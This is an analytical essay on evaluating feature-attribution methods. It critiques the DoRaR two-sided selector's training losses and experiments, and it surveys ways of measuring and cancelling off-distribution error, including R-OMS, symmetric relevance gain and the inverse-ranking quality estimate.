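Qin and colleagues say that the reconstruction loss brings r₁ closer to the natural data distribution. They illustrate this with one digit rebuilt from four chunks, but they do not measure how closely the reconstructions resemble real images. The losses give several reasons to doubt the claim, although the paper's experiments do not test those reasons.

DoRaR trains its generators with an absolute-error loss, which pushes each pixel separately toward its median value. The generators do not draw samples from a conditional distribution. Suppose the selected chunks show that a digit has one more stroke, which is equally likely to be in any of three places. Each place is dark two times out of three, so the median is dark everywhere and the stroke disappears. When pixels take many shades of grey, separate medians tend to produce a blurred image. In both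 cases the result can be unlike any real digit.

The prediction loss pulls the generator in another direction, toward an image whose predicted class probabilities match the mix of classes that share the same x₁. If 70% of the images with that x₁ are 3s and 30% are 8s, and f recognises both with confidence, l3 is lowest when f gives r₁ a probability of 0.7 for "3". This is close to v(K), the average over conditional fills, so the number may be right. But that average comes from realistic 3s and realistic 8s, while G1 has to produce 0.7 with one image, and few real digits look 70% like a 3 and 30% like an 8.

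This can bring back off-distribution error, as in the example of two features that are always equal, where the output g(0,1) is an accident of training. Suppose F selects both features, so G2 receives only noise. If G2 always produces (1,1) or always produces (0,0), the explained model is completely confident and wrong half the time, which makes the average cross-entropy infinite. If g(0,1) = 0.9, the impossible input (0,1) gives an average cross-entropy of only 1.20, so training will favor that output. The reconstruction loss does not prevent this, because the average error is 0.5 for all three outputs. A different training run with g(0,1) = 0.5 would lower l4 to 0.69, so l4 still depends on the accident whose influence reconstruction was supposed to remove.

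For images, the balance between the losses makes the problem worse. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing 8 of the 784 pixels from black to white adds at most about 0.01 to l1. If the change raises the probability of the right class from 0.5 to 0.9, l3 falls by 0.59. With β = 1, G1 can therefore lower l3 by far more than it raises l1 by adding a small pattern that the explained model responds to. The fall in l3 would still outweigh the increase in the weighted l1 with β = 10, the largest value that Qin and colleagues tried.

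On the second side, F's objective rewards a high l2, so F is trained to produce masks from which G2 reconstructs the image badly. A bad reconstruction can still be realistic, for example if it shows a different digit, but F's objective does not favour realistic ones. The explained model may therefore receive its least realistic inputs on the side that is supposed to check for leakage.

If the generators were trained in advance, without l3 and l4, they would not be optimized for the explained model's output. They would still produce pixelwise medians, so DoRaR would also need a generator that draws varied samples, such as VAEAC or a diffusion model. Such a generator could not learn a code together with F, but it would no longer adapt to F's masks, and G2 would stop learning to counter those masks.

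## What do DoRaR's experiments show about the second side?

DoRaR beat six other attribution methods in most of its developers' tests, but it is much less clear how much of this advantage comes from the second side. The other methods were LIME, REAL-X, VIBI, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Feature Inversion. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and Guided Feature Inversion builds its mask from the network's internal activations.

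### How the test scores both sides

Qin and colleagues object to ordinary removal tests because a feature's importance depends on which other features are present. In a photograph of a ship, two pixels of the hull are little help in identifying it, and one pixel of sky and one of water are a better clue. But if we already have 62 pixels of the ship, two more may complete its outline and be more useful than the sky and water. No single ranking of the pixels is right in both cases, so they fix the number and size of the units in advance and score the whole selection as a group.

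For each method, the DoRaR paper trains new generators on that method's selections, using DoRaR's noise and losses. The explained model then classifies the reconstructed inputs. The model's accuracy is a1 on inputs rebuilt from the selected features (higher is better) and a2 on inputs rebuilt from the remaining features (lower is better).

One method counts as better than another if its a1 is at least as high, its a2 is no higher, and it uses no more units and no larger ones. This partial order leaves two methods unranked if one has the better a1 and the other has the better a2. It ignores random variation, so a difference of 0.05 points counts as much as one of 50.

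The test closely resembles DoRaR's training because its scores, a1 and a2, are the accuracies that correspond to the prediction losses l3 and l4. DoRaR's selector was therefore trained for this test, while LIME and the gradient methods were not.

A weak generator lowers both a1, which makes an explanation look worse than it is, and a2, which makes it look better. Qin and colleagues use the same simple generators for every method and argue that any differences must therefore come from the selectors. This is true only if the generators work equally well with every method's masks.

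### Handwritten digits

For digits, the model being explained was a small convolutional network with 93% accuracy. Each entry below shows a1, then a2, in percent, for selections of 4 to 24 of the 49 chunks.

| Method | 4 chunks | 8 chunks | 12 chunks | 24 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoRaR | 81.30 / 88.18 | 86.29 / 84.70 | 88.65 / 72.22 | 89.10 / 13.03 |
| REAL-X | 80.70 / 88.80 | 85.83 / 85.60 | 88.60 / 82.40 | 89.00 / 72.80 |
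| VIBI | 72.00 / 88.03 | 84.61 / 85.80 | 85.81 / 80.70 | 89.60 / 40.11 |
| Guided Feature Inversion | 51.71 / 89.05 | 73.75 / 85.23 | 81.12 / 79.98 | 87.37 / 59.37 |
| LIME | 58.58 / 89.78 | 68.31 / 87.95 | 75.23 / 86.48 | 83.20 / 76.46 |
| Gradients | 18.07 / 90.81 | 24.86 / 89.18 | 42.45 / 88.29 | 75.31 / 78.13 |
| SmoothGrad | 15.14 / 90.82 | 24.40 / 89.87 | 36.62 / 88.33 | 71.28 / 82.12 |

The standard deviations are about 0.2 to 0.6 points. They come from five evaluations of each method and are meant to show the variation caused by the generators.

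With four chunks selected, a2 varies by less than 3 points across the methods, while a1 varies by 66. The other 45 chunks are almost always enough to identify the digit, whichever four a method removes. DoRaR's a1 and a2 are each about 0.6 points better than REAL-X's, which is not much more than one standard deviation.

Qin and colleagues say that a high a2 can expose label leakage, but VIBI, which they show leaking, has the lowest a2 at four chunks. Neither DoRaR nor VIBI is therefore better on both a1 and a2 at this size, although the difference in a2 is well within the noise. VIBI also counts as better than LIME at all four sizes. Its a1 of 72.00 could come from real evidence, from a code that the new generator learned to decode, or from both. A network trained on VIBI's masks alone, like the one Rong and colleagues used, would show how much the masks reveal.

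The second side can help much more when the selection is large. REAL-X reaches an a1 of 88.60 with 12 chunks and only 89.00 with 24, so the first side gives it almost no guidance about where to put the extra 12. Those extra chunks lower REAL-X's a2 by about 10 points, while DoRaR's lower its a2 by 59 points, almost to the 11.4% achieved by always answering "1". Qin and colleagues give the same explanation for the difference, and their example images show that REAL-X leaves informative parts of the digit unselected.

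However, the second side cannot account for the whole difference. VIBI and REAL-X both lack a second side, but VIBI's a2 at 24 chunks is 40.11, 33 points lower than REAL-X's. Part of the gap between REAL-X and DoRaR could therefore come from other training differences.

The digits also make a low a2 easy to achieve at this size. The dataset's creators scaled every digit to fit within a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which has the area of 25 chunks. A fixed mask over the middle of the image would hide most of nearly every digit. Qin and colleagues do not report a baseline of this kind, so an a2 of 13.03 does not show that DoRaR adapts its selection to each image.

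Neither score directly penalises useless chunks once the size of the selection is fixed. If 12 chunks already give a high a1 and a low a2, another 12 blank ones will not worsen either score. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, 2024) instead separates soundness, the degree to which the attributed features are truly predictive, from completeness, how well the attribution reveals all the predictive features. The extra blank chunks would make an explanation less sound but no more complete.

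### Small photographs

The CIFAR-10 experiment used a stronger classifier, with 95% accuracy, and photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each divided into 64 chunks. Qin and colleagues also tested selecting individual pixels. Four chunks cover the same area as 64 pixels, and eight cover the same area as 128. Each entry again gives a1, then a2.

| Method | 4 chunks | 8 chunks | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
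| DoRaR | 36.33 / 49.11 | 39.83 / 48.84 | 39.92 / 49.47 | 44.35 / 48.40 |
| REAL-X | 32.80 / 49.67 | 39.89 / 49.46 | 38.11 / 51.97 | 44.32 / 50.83 |
| VIBI | 26.60 / 48.90 | 30.34 / 48.42 | 29.24 / 49.96 | 35.15 / 49.46 |

DoRaR has the highest a1 in three of the four settings and is within 0.1 points of REAL-X in the fourth. VIBI again has the lowest a2 for both chunk sizes. For all seven methods in all four settings, a2 is between 48% and 54%.

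These values are low for images that are almost complete. After DoRaR selects four chunks, the generator still receives the other 60, or 94% of the photograph, but the classifier's accuracy on the rebuilt image is only 49%. The missing chunks are unlikely to explain this, because the seven methods remove different chunks and a2 is close to 50% for all of them, even for plain gradients, whose poorly chosen chunks give an a1 of only 28%. The reconstruction itself must therefore lose much of what the classifier needs.

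When DoRaR selects 128 pixels, an eighth of the image, accuracy is 44.35% from the selected pixels and 48.40% from the rest. Seven times as much of the image raises accuracy by only 4 points, which also suggests that the generator limits both scores.

These results also cast doubt on DoRaR's solution to off-distribution error, which relies on reconstruction to turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar ones. The classifier recognises 95% of real photographs but about half of the rebuilt ones, so the rebuilt images are probably unlike those it learned from. Giving it the original photograph with four noisy chunks might have worked better, but Qin and colleagues do not report that comparison.

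A table comparing the seven methods lists DoRaR as free of both artifacts and leakage. No experiment measures how far the reconstructions are from real data, so the support for this claim comes from the design, the accuracy scores and example images. In the examples, gradient methods select scattered chunks away from the digit, while DoRaR's selections look more sensible, but this does not show that the reconstructions were realistic.

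### Mouse movements with a known answer

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "concrete evidence" that a higher a1 and a lower a2 identify the true explanation for digits or photographs, so they built a dataset in which they knew where the true explanation was.

Eighteen people performed a task of ten consecutive mouse movements, producing 2,437 recordings. In half of each person's recordings, the researchers replaced the first 16 points of the last movement with four straight segments, each horizontal or vertical and four points long. The start and end positions stayed the same. A classifier trained to distinguish altered from unaltered recordings recognised the altered ones with 99.78% accuracy. Each attribution method selected four segments of four points, and its hit rate was the share of those points within the altered stretch.

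| Method | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 79.20% |
| DoRaR | 76.51% |
| Gradients | 32.70% |
| REAL-X | 25.43% |
| LIME | 21.01% |
| Guided Feature Inversion | 13.31% |
| VIBI | 0% |

VIBI is the paper's clearest example of leakage. Its own predictor reached 97% accuracy from the selected points, although none of them came from the part of the recording that distinguished the classes.

DoRaR's large lead over REAL-X is the best evidence in the paper for the second side. Any one of the four straight segments may be enough to recognise an altered recording, as in the OR function. If so, a one-sided method would gain nothing by selecting the other three after finding one, and its hit rate would be about 25%, close to REAL-X's. A method that also had to remove the evidence from the rest of the recording would need to select all four. DoRaR's hit rate of 76.51% would correspond to finding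 about three of them.

This explanation fits the averages but is still a guess, because REAL-X also differs from DoRaR in explaining its own predictor instead of the classifier and in using no generator. Testing DoRaR without the second side would separate that side's effect from these other differences, but Qin and colleagues did not do this on this dataset.

SmoothGrad, which uses neither a generator nor a second side, did slightly better than DoRaR. Its main disadvantage is that it is slower. It took 29 seconds to explain 100 digits, while a trained DoRaR selector took 0.17 seconds.

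SmoothGrad had the lowest a1 of all seven methods at every size on the digits, but the highest hit rate on the mouse movements, the only dataset with a known answer. It may work better on mouse movements than on images, or a1 and a2 may not reliably identify good explanations. Qin and colleagues could have checked this by reporting a1 and a2 for the mouse movements, but they give only hit rates.

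### Removing one ingredient at a time

Comparisons with other methods cannot isolate the second side, because the methods differ in too many ways. Only an ablation can do so, and Qin and colleagues ran one on the digits. Their baseline has a selector and one generator. They added the background noise, the reconstruction loss and the second side, alone and in every combination, which gives eight versions. Four pairs of versions differ only in the second side:

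| Without the second side | With the second side |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline + second side |
| Noise | Noise + second side |
| Reconstruction loss | Reconstruction loss + second side |
| Noise + reconstruction loss | Full DoRaR |

This is a good design, but the paper only plots the results as points of a1 against a2 and does not report the size of the change within each pair. According to the text, the baseline always did worst, the full method did best overall when both scores count, and the reconstruction loss did little unless combined with something else. The text does not discuss what the second side adds when the other two ingredients are already present, which is the comparison that matters most for DoRaR.

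The ablation also covers only selections of 4 and 8 chunks. With 4 chunks, even methods as different as SmoothGrad and DoRaR have an a2 within 3 points of each other, and α gives the second side a weight of only 0.08. The ablation omits the 24-chunk setting, where DoRaR has its largest lead, so we cannot tell how much of the drop in a2 from REAL-X's 72.80 to DoRaR's 13.03 comes from the second side.

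All eight versions were tested with the full DoRaR procedure, which uses new generators and noisy backgrounds. Selectors trained without noise were therefore tested on a different kind of fill than they were trained on, and only the full version was trained under all the test conditions. Some of its advantage may come from this match. Qin and colleagues conclude that judging both the selected and the leftover features "can guarantee the reliability of explanations", a much stronger claim than this evidence supports.

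### Later selectors with and without a second side

No independent replication of DoRaR appears to have been published. The closest later method is COMET, which Zhang, Lee and Wang, in *Comprehensive Attribution* (2024), developed for image classifiers that explain themselves. Its selector produces a mask with values between 0 and 1, and a predictor trains on the selected regions. A second classifier, called the detector, receives the leftover regions. The selector minimises

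predictor's loss − a·(detector's loss) + a penalty for large masks.

The weight a controls the second side and is unrelated to a1 and a2. COMET fills removed pixels with the dataset mean instead of reconstructing them, so it tests a second side without a generator.

Zhang and colleagues compared the masks with the object outlines that come with ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. They found that the match "decreases dramatically" when a is zero, which switches off the second side. This tests the second side more directly than any comparison between DoRaR and REAL-X. But the score rewards masks that cover the whole object, which a second side naturally favours. A one-sided mask that shows only a duck's beak gets a low score even if the beak is all the classifier needs.

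COMET trains its detector on complete images and then freezes it. Zhang and colleagues also tried training the detector alongside the other networks on the leftover regions, much as DoRaR trains G2. This lowered the outline score on ImageNet-9 from 76.38 to 71.41. They argue that a detector trained on leftovers learns noise and becomes worse at finding real evidence.

DoRaR's removal test gave less consistent results. It measured the predictor's accuracy after removing the top 20% of pixels, where lower is better. The frozen detector did better on ImageNet-9 (2.07% against 14.23% for the trained detector), but the trained detector did slightly better on the NICO++ dataset (1.87% against 2.74%).

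Freezing the detector brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best selector removes all the evidence, but they assume that the detector gives accurate probabilities for partly masked images, which it was not trained on. The detector's loss is higher when it is confidently wrong than when it is uncertain, so the selector can gain more by causing confident errors than by removing all the evidence.

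The 2.07% accuracy on ImageNet-9 is a warning sign for the same reason. If the masked images contained no information, we would expect the predictor to be right about 11% of the time, the rate for random guessing among nine classes. Its lower accuracy means the masked images push it towards wrong classes, perhaps because the remaining background suggests another class or because the predictor responds erratically to the mask.

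Another difficulty is that COMET's soft masks dim regions without fully removing them. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) found that COMET highlights important regions but that its classifier also uses the dimmed ones. A mask value of 0.05 leaves 5% of a pixel's difference from the mean, which a person can hardly see but a network can amplify. COMET reached 94.33% accuracy on ImageNet-9, compared with 91.16% for an ordinary network of the same type, but this therefore does not show that the highlighted regions are sufficient for classification.

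Random noise makes such traces harder to recover, because the network cannot subtract an unpredictable fill. Hide&Seek relies on this. It has soft masks and noise much like DoRaR's, but no second side. When Ellinson and colleagues tested it on synthetic data, it almost always kept the switch variable, so noise was enough in those tests to prevent the leakage that DoRaR's second side is meant to stop. However, the data had only 11 features, and the comparison did not include DoRaR.

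The noise did not solve every problem with correlated features. Ellinson and colleagues also generated artificial labels from real credit-card records, with age as the switch variable. In the three tasks with a switch, Hide&Seek found 87–96% of the relevant features, compared with 58–80% for INVASE and 48–79% for REAL-X, but 28–39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. In one task without a switch, Hide&Seek found only 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE, which replaces removed features with zeros, found all of them and selected no irrelevant ones.

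## How is off-distribution error measured, and does scoring from both sides cancel it?

The DoRaR paper does not measure how far its reconstructions are from real data. We can judge filled inputs in four main ways: compute their likelihood under a density model, train a classifier to tell them from real inputs, compare sets of filled and real images with an image-quality distance, or look at how the explained model responds to them. The first three describe only the inputs, but off-distribution error also depends on the explained model, because a strange input does little harm to an attribution if the model handles it sensibly.

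### Likelihood under a density model

A density model gives an input a high value if real data are common around it and a low value if they are rare. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, used one to compare four fills for masked time series. Their density model, kernel density estimation, places a small bump of probability around every real series and adds up the bumps. They also computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the whole set of filled series and the whole set of real ones. These are the results for two of their four synthetic datasets:

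| Fill | FreqShapes: log-likelihood (higher is better) | FreqShapes: MMD (lower is better) | SeqComb-UV: log-likelihood | SeqComb-UV: MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −36.7 | 0.077 | −90.1 | 0.167 |
| Mean | −36.5 | 0.078 | −83.0 | 0.111 |
| Random background noise | −53.9 | 0.024 | −100.1 | 0.009 |
| Learned generator | −28.8 | 0.016 | −57.9 | 0.078 |

Noise has the worst likelihood on both datasets, but on SeqComb-UV it has the best MMD, well ahead of the generator. This is probably because likelihood is computed for each series separately, so it doesn't capture how alike a constant fill makes them. MMD compares whole sets, so it can detect the missing variety. Noise also has the worst KL divergence on both datasets, and the generator has the best. But this isn't independent evidence, because Zheng and colleagues trained the generator to keep a KL divergence from the data low.

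Likelihood can also mislead when inputs have many features. Suppose real inputs consist of 784 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The all-zero input then has the highest density, and its log-density is about 392 above that of a typical real input. But real inputs lie about 28 units away from it and almost never come much closer. Replacing features with their mean moves an input towards this point, which raises its likelihood but makes it less realistic.

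For text, a language model already provides a likelihood. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used the explained model itself, Gemma-2b, to score how likely altered film-review sentences were. An altered sentence counted as off-distribution if it was less likely than 99% of 200 real sentences. They tested a version of Gemma they had fine-tuned to classify the sentences and a general version trained to follow instructions. The table shows the share of sentences that counted as off-distribution when a gradient method chose the words to replace.

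| Replacement for the chosen words | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| "Unknown word" token | 0.6% | 97.5% |
| Nothing (words deleted) | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Words from a generator (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to corrupted text, but the test may instead have stopped working on the fine-tuned model. About 1% of real sentences exceed the threshold by design, yet 0.0% of sentences full of mask tokens do. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise unusual text.

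The test looks more informative for the instruction-following model, where different generators led to similar rankings of attribution methods, while the other replacements led to conflicting ones. The generator's low rate shows that it wrote fluent text, but its task was to change the predicted label, not to sample from the conditional distribution.

### Detectors and image-quality distances

The second approach trains a classifier on equal numbers of real and filled inputs. An ideal classifier would output

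D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_filled(x)),

so an output of 0.2 would mean that such an input is four times as common among filled inputs as among real ones. A trained classifier only approximates this. If it cannot tell the two kinds apart, the fill may be perfect or the classifier may be weak. A strong classifier has the opposite problem, since it can detect traces that the explained model ignores.

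A GAN already contains such a classifier, the discriminator. *Controlling the Fidelity and Diversity of Deep Generative Models via Pseudo Density* (2024) tested whether the discriminator's output can measure how realistic a single image is. Earlier work had found that it can for low-dimensional data, but the 2024 paper found that it worked badly for high-resolution faces made by StyleGAN2, a large GAN.

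Image-quality distances compare sets of images using features from another trained network, usually Inception-v3. The best known, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones. *RODEO* (2025), a method for detecting outliers, also uses density and coverage. Both use a ball around each real image that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated image. Density is the average number of balls that a generated image falls into, divided by k. A generator that returned the same excellent photograph a thousand times could have high density, but its coverage would be close to zero.

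These distances are a poor match for attribution. They average over many images, so they can miss the rare masks that make a classifier respond erratically, and a search tends to find those masks. They also don't measure whether each fill suits its own photograph, so a set of completed images can resemble the set of real ones even if many fills are wrong for the pixels around them.

### The explained model's own response

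Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, argue that we should ask whether the explained model can handle an input, not whether the input resembles the data. They measure this with the reference out-of-model-scope score (R-OMS):

1. Divide a photograph into regions and put them in a random order.
2. Remove the regions one after another, using the fill under test.
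3. After each removal, record the model's probability for the class it originally predicted.
4. Average these probabilities over all the steps, and then over random orders and photographs.

If a photograph has four regions and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. A fill with a high R-OMS lets the model recognise the original class even when much of the photograph is missing. Blücher and colleagues treat such fills as reliable.

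They track the original class's probability because the highest probability across all classes can be misleading. If the fill adds parts of other photographs, a model that no longer recognizes the dog may assign a high probability to "duck", which raises the highest probability while the probability of "dog" stays low.

They compared five fills:

| Fill | What replaces a removed region | Depends on the photograph? |
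|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average colour of the dataset | No |
| Training set | The same region of a random training image | No |
| Histogram | One colour sampled from the photograph | Yes |
| cv2 | A simple continuation of the surrounding pixels | Yes |
| Diffusion | Content generated by a diffusion model | Yes |

The three explained models were a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure, and a vision transformer. Blücher and colleagues also varied the number of regions and their shape, from plain squares to outlines of whole objects. For each choice, they measured how far R-OMS could move when only that choice changed. The typical variation was:

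| Choice | Variation in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Fill | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of regions | 0.037 |

The choice of fill matters most, and diffusion consistently had the highest R-OMS. Filling with pieces of training images did badly because the pieces, though taken from real photographs, don't match the rest of the image.

The effects of the other choices depend on the fill, which these averages don't show. Mean, histogram and training-set fills worked better with a few large regions, while cv2 and diffusion worked better with many small ones. Regions that follow object outlines raised R-OMS for the first three fills, perhaps because the outline reveals the object, as in label leakage. Such regions lowered R-OMS for cv2 and diffusion, which blended them poorly into their surroundings.

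### Why the same fill harms one network and not another

The effect of the model also varies more than its average of 0.055 suggests. When Blücher and colleagues filled regions with the mean colour, the standard ResNet-50 soon stopped predicting the original class, while the ResNet-50 with modern training remained confident in the correct class even when most of the photograph was missing. Only one of the five set-ups behind the average used mean fill, and none used histogram fill, the other case where they report a large difference between the two networks.

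Blücher and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two networks were trained. Modern training alters the images heavily, so the network learns to ignore patches of a single colour and use the rest of the image. They did not test which alteration has this effect.

Jain and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the filled regions rather than the visible ones, as with the flatworm image classified as a crossword puzzle. Their ResNet-50, trained only on randomly cropped and mirrored photographs, showed the bias when regions were filled with black, the mean colour or random colours. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise many of the blurred objects.

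They then trained the same architecture again with half of the patches blacked out at random, and it kept its predictions much longer as they removed patches, so the difference came from training. The change in training also affected a removal test of LIME's explanations. With the ordinary ResNet-50, removing random patches changed the predictions about as fast as removing the patches that LIME ranked highest. With the retrained network, removing LIME's highest-ranked patches changed the predictions clearly faster than removing random ones.

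The same grey patch can therefore cause a large off-distribution error in one network and very little in another. Measures computed only from the images can't detect this difference, because both networks receive the same images.

### What a high R-OMS can hide

R-OMS measures how well the model can still identify the original class, so a fill can score well by leaving information in the image. In the extreme case, a fill that restored the original pixels would get an excellent score without removing anything. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found a milder version of this problem. Filling each region of an image with its own average colour removed less information than filling all regions with one colour, especially when the regions were small.

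A generator that redraws the object more often than the visible pixels warrant also gets a high score. The example of two features that are always equal makes the problem exact. We again explain the output for (1,1), and g is the model's output for the impossible inputs (0,1) and (1,0). Averaging over zero, one and two removed features gives:

| Fill | One feature removed | Both removed | R-OMS |
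|---|---|---|---|
| Always draws ones | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Training set, g = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Training set, g = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

The correct score is 0.83, but the biased generator scores higher. R-OMS also gives nearly the same score to the conditional fill and to a training-set fill that produces impossible inputs, because g happens to be close to 1. For real photographs we don't know the correct score, so we can't tell whether a score is too high.

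One result suggests that redrawing was not the main reason for diffusion's high scores. For the vision transformer, which can drop regions without adding content, R-OMS was nearly the same with diffusion as with dropped regions, and the model's internal activations were similar. If diffusion often added evidence that the visible pixels did not support, we would expect it to score higher than dropping regions. But the effects of redrawn objects and visual artefacts could have cancelled out, and the comparison covers only one model.

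*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* removes randomly chosen pixels and uses the resulting score as a lower bound to estimate the impact of off-distribution inputs. It then compares removal tests, including its own, by the average distance between this bound and the scores each test gives to attribution methods. Random pixels can also contain real evidence, however, so the bound reflects both lost information and off-distribution inputs.

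### Removing features from both ends

R-OMS is also the score that a random attribution would get in a removal test. This matters because the fill changes which attribution methods rank highest. In one example, Blücher and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. With training-set fill, Integrated Gradients came first when they removed the most influential regions first, and last when they removed the least influential ones first. With diffusion fill, the two results were reversed.

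The fill limits how well an attribution can do in each test. If R-OMS is 0.2, removing the most influential regions first can lower the average probability by at most 0.2 relative to random removal, while removing the least influential first can raise it by up to 0.8. When the possible difference from random removal is small, the test separates good and bad methods poorly. In the experiments, differences between methods grew with R-OMS in the most-influential-first test (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank in the other test (−0.92).

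Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two tests in the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = average probability, least influential first − average probability, most influential first.

This is the gap between the two curves. A larger gap is better, and a random attribution scores zero. For removing the most influential regions first, their paper labels a high average as better in one equation but treats a low average as better in a figure and the final formula. A low average is better, since removing important regions should lower the probability quickly.

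The tests were compared on 100 ImageNet photographs with 40 removal strategies, combining the five fills, four numbers of regions and the two ResNet-50s. The most-influential-first test produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and the least-influential-first test 23. SRG produced only 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. SRG's scores were also more stable across the 40 strategies. For example, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 in the separate tests, measured relative to random removal.

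### Which errors cancel?

SRG is closely related to the two-sided objectives for choosing an explanation. If T_k is the set of the k highest-ranked regions, then SRG is the average over all sizes k of

v(T_k) − v(T_kᶜ).

Fong and colleagues used this hybrid objective for one fixed size. Its first term is a preservation test and its second is a deletion test.

Averaging over all sizes is important for cancelling errors. At any one size, the two tests usually fill different amounts of the photograph, so we would not expect their errors to be equal. Over all sizes, each number of filled regions occurs once on each side, so an error that depends only on that number cancels exactly. DoRaR's a1 and a2 come from a single size, so subtracting one from the other would not have this advantage.

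Errors that depend on which regions we remove do not cancel. The following invented numbers show both cases for two attributions, A and B:

| Attribution and fill | Least influential first | Most influential first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, realistic fill | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A, crude fill that lowers both curves equally | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| A, crude fill with an extra error | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
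| B, realistic fill | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| B, crude fill that lowers both curves equally | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

When the crude fill lowers both curves by 0.30, the gaps stay the same and B remains better. But suppose A's most influential regions are scattered across the photograph, and removing them leaves a pattern like a crossword puzzle. The classifier responds to the pattern, and A's second curve falls by another 0.10. SRG includes all of this off-distribution error, so A now appears better than B.

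The measured gap equals the true gap plus the average error in the first curve minus the average error in the second. The errors also have to be additive to leave the gap unchanged. A fill that halved every probability would also halve the gap, though the ranking of methods under that fill would stay the same. The low variance of LRP's SRG score suggests that, at least for LRP, much of the shift between fills was roughly equal on both sides.

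Blücher and colleagues conclude that SRG makes a compute-intensive diffusion model unnecessary for such benchmarks. As a check, they compared how attribution methods ranked under SRG with the cv2 fill, which takes little compute, and under the most-influential-first test with diffusion. LRP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input kept the same order. PredDiff and ArchAttribute, which remove regions themselves, swapped places, but they also used different fills in the two comparisons.

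Agreement between rankings is still weaker evidence than it may seem, because a test that always ranked methods alphabetically would produce the same ranking under all 40 strategies. SRG also gives the model exactly the same filled images as the separate tests, so although its rankings agree better, the inputs are no closer to real data.

Cai and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for tests that retrain the model. For a good attribution, accuracy should be higher after removing the lowest-ranked features than after removing the highest-ranked ones. They leave a full method for future work.

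### Comparing an attribution with its reverse

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, AAAI 2025) uses the same subtraction for a different purpose, which is to estimate how good an attribution's score is for a particular input. A score of 0.6 in a removal test may be excellent for one photograph and average for another, and finding out which would require comparing the attribution with every other possible ranking of the features. The paper's Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) instead compares it only with the reversed ranking, subtracting the reversed ranking's score from the original score. For a removal test that averages the model's output, QGE is the same gap as SRG. It also works with other quality measures, such as how well an attribution matches a known object.

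QGE was tested on two small datasets where every possible ranking could be scored. One had ten features and therefore 10! = 3,628,800 rankings. QGE ordered about 85% of pairs of rankings the same way as the original score. The usual method, which subtracts the score of a random ranking, had to average more than six random rankings to do as well, whereas QGE needs only one extra evaluation.

This success does not show that QGE removes off-distribution error. Eiras-Franco and colleagues filled removed features with zeros and checked how well QGE preserved the original score's ordering. If off-distribution inputs distort the original score, QGE does well on this check by reproducing the distortion. They repeated the experiment with models trained on masked inputs, and QGE kept its advantage over a single random ranking. At least part of its benefit therefore comes from replacing a noisy comparison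 with a fixed one.

A second experiment tested reliability more broadly, by checking whether a score barely changes after a small disturbance to the input or the model and changes clearly after a large one. On a combined reliability scale from 0 to 1, the removal test on ImageNet scored 0.85 with QGE, compared with 0.63 when subtracting a random ranking. QGE made little difference for two measures of whether an attribution lies on the object.

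### Making deletions familiar to the model

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, change the model instead of the fill or the score. Their in-domain single-deletion score, presented at NeurIPS 2024, works as follows:

1. Divide each image into 16 square patches.
2. Fine-tune the model on ordinary images and, half the time, on images with one random patch set to zero.
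3. For a test image, delete each patch in turn and record how much the model's score for the correct class falls.
4. Add up the attribution within each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 falls and the 16 attribution totals, and average it over all test images.

The test deletes one patch at a time, as in training, so the model has learned to handle such images. Training masks are random, and the test deletes each patch of every image in turn. The attribution method therefore never chooses a mask, so the mask cannot leak the class. The retraining tests described earlier lack this protection.

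Hesse and colleagues tested models on images after deleting the patch whose removal did the most damage. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on these images from 41.9% to 54.0%, as intended, and its accuracy on complete images rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. The choice of fill mattered little. The ranking of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for zeros when random patches were used for both training and testing, and 0.96 when blurred patches were used.

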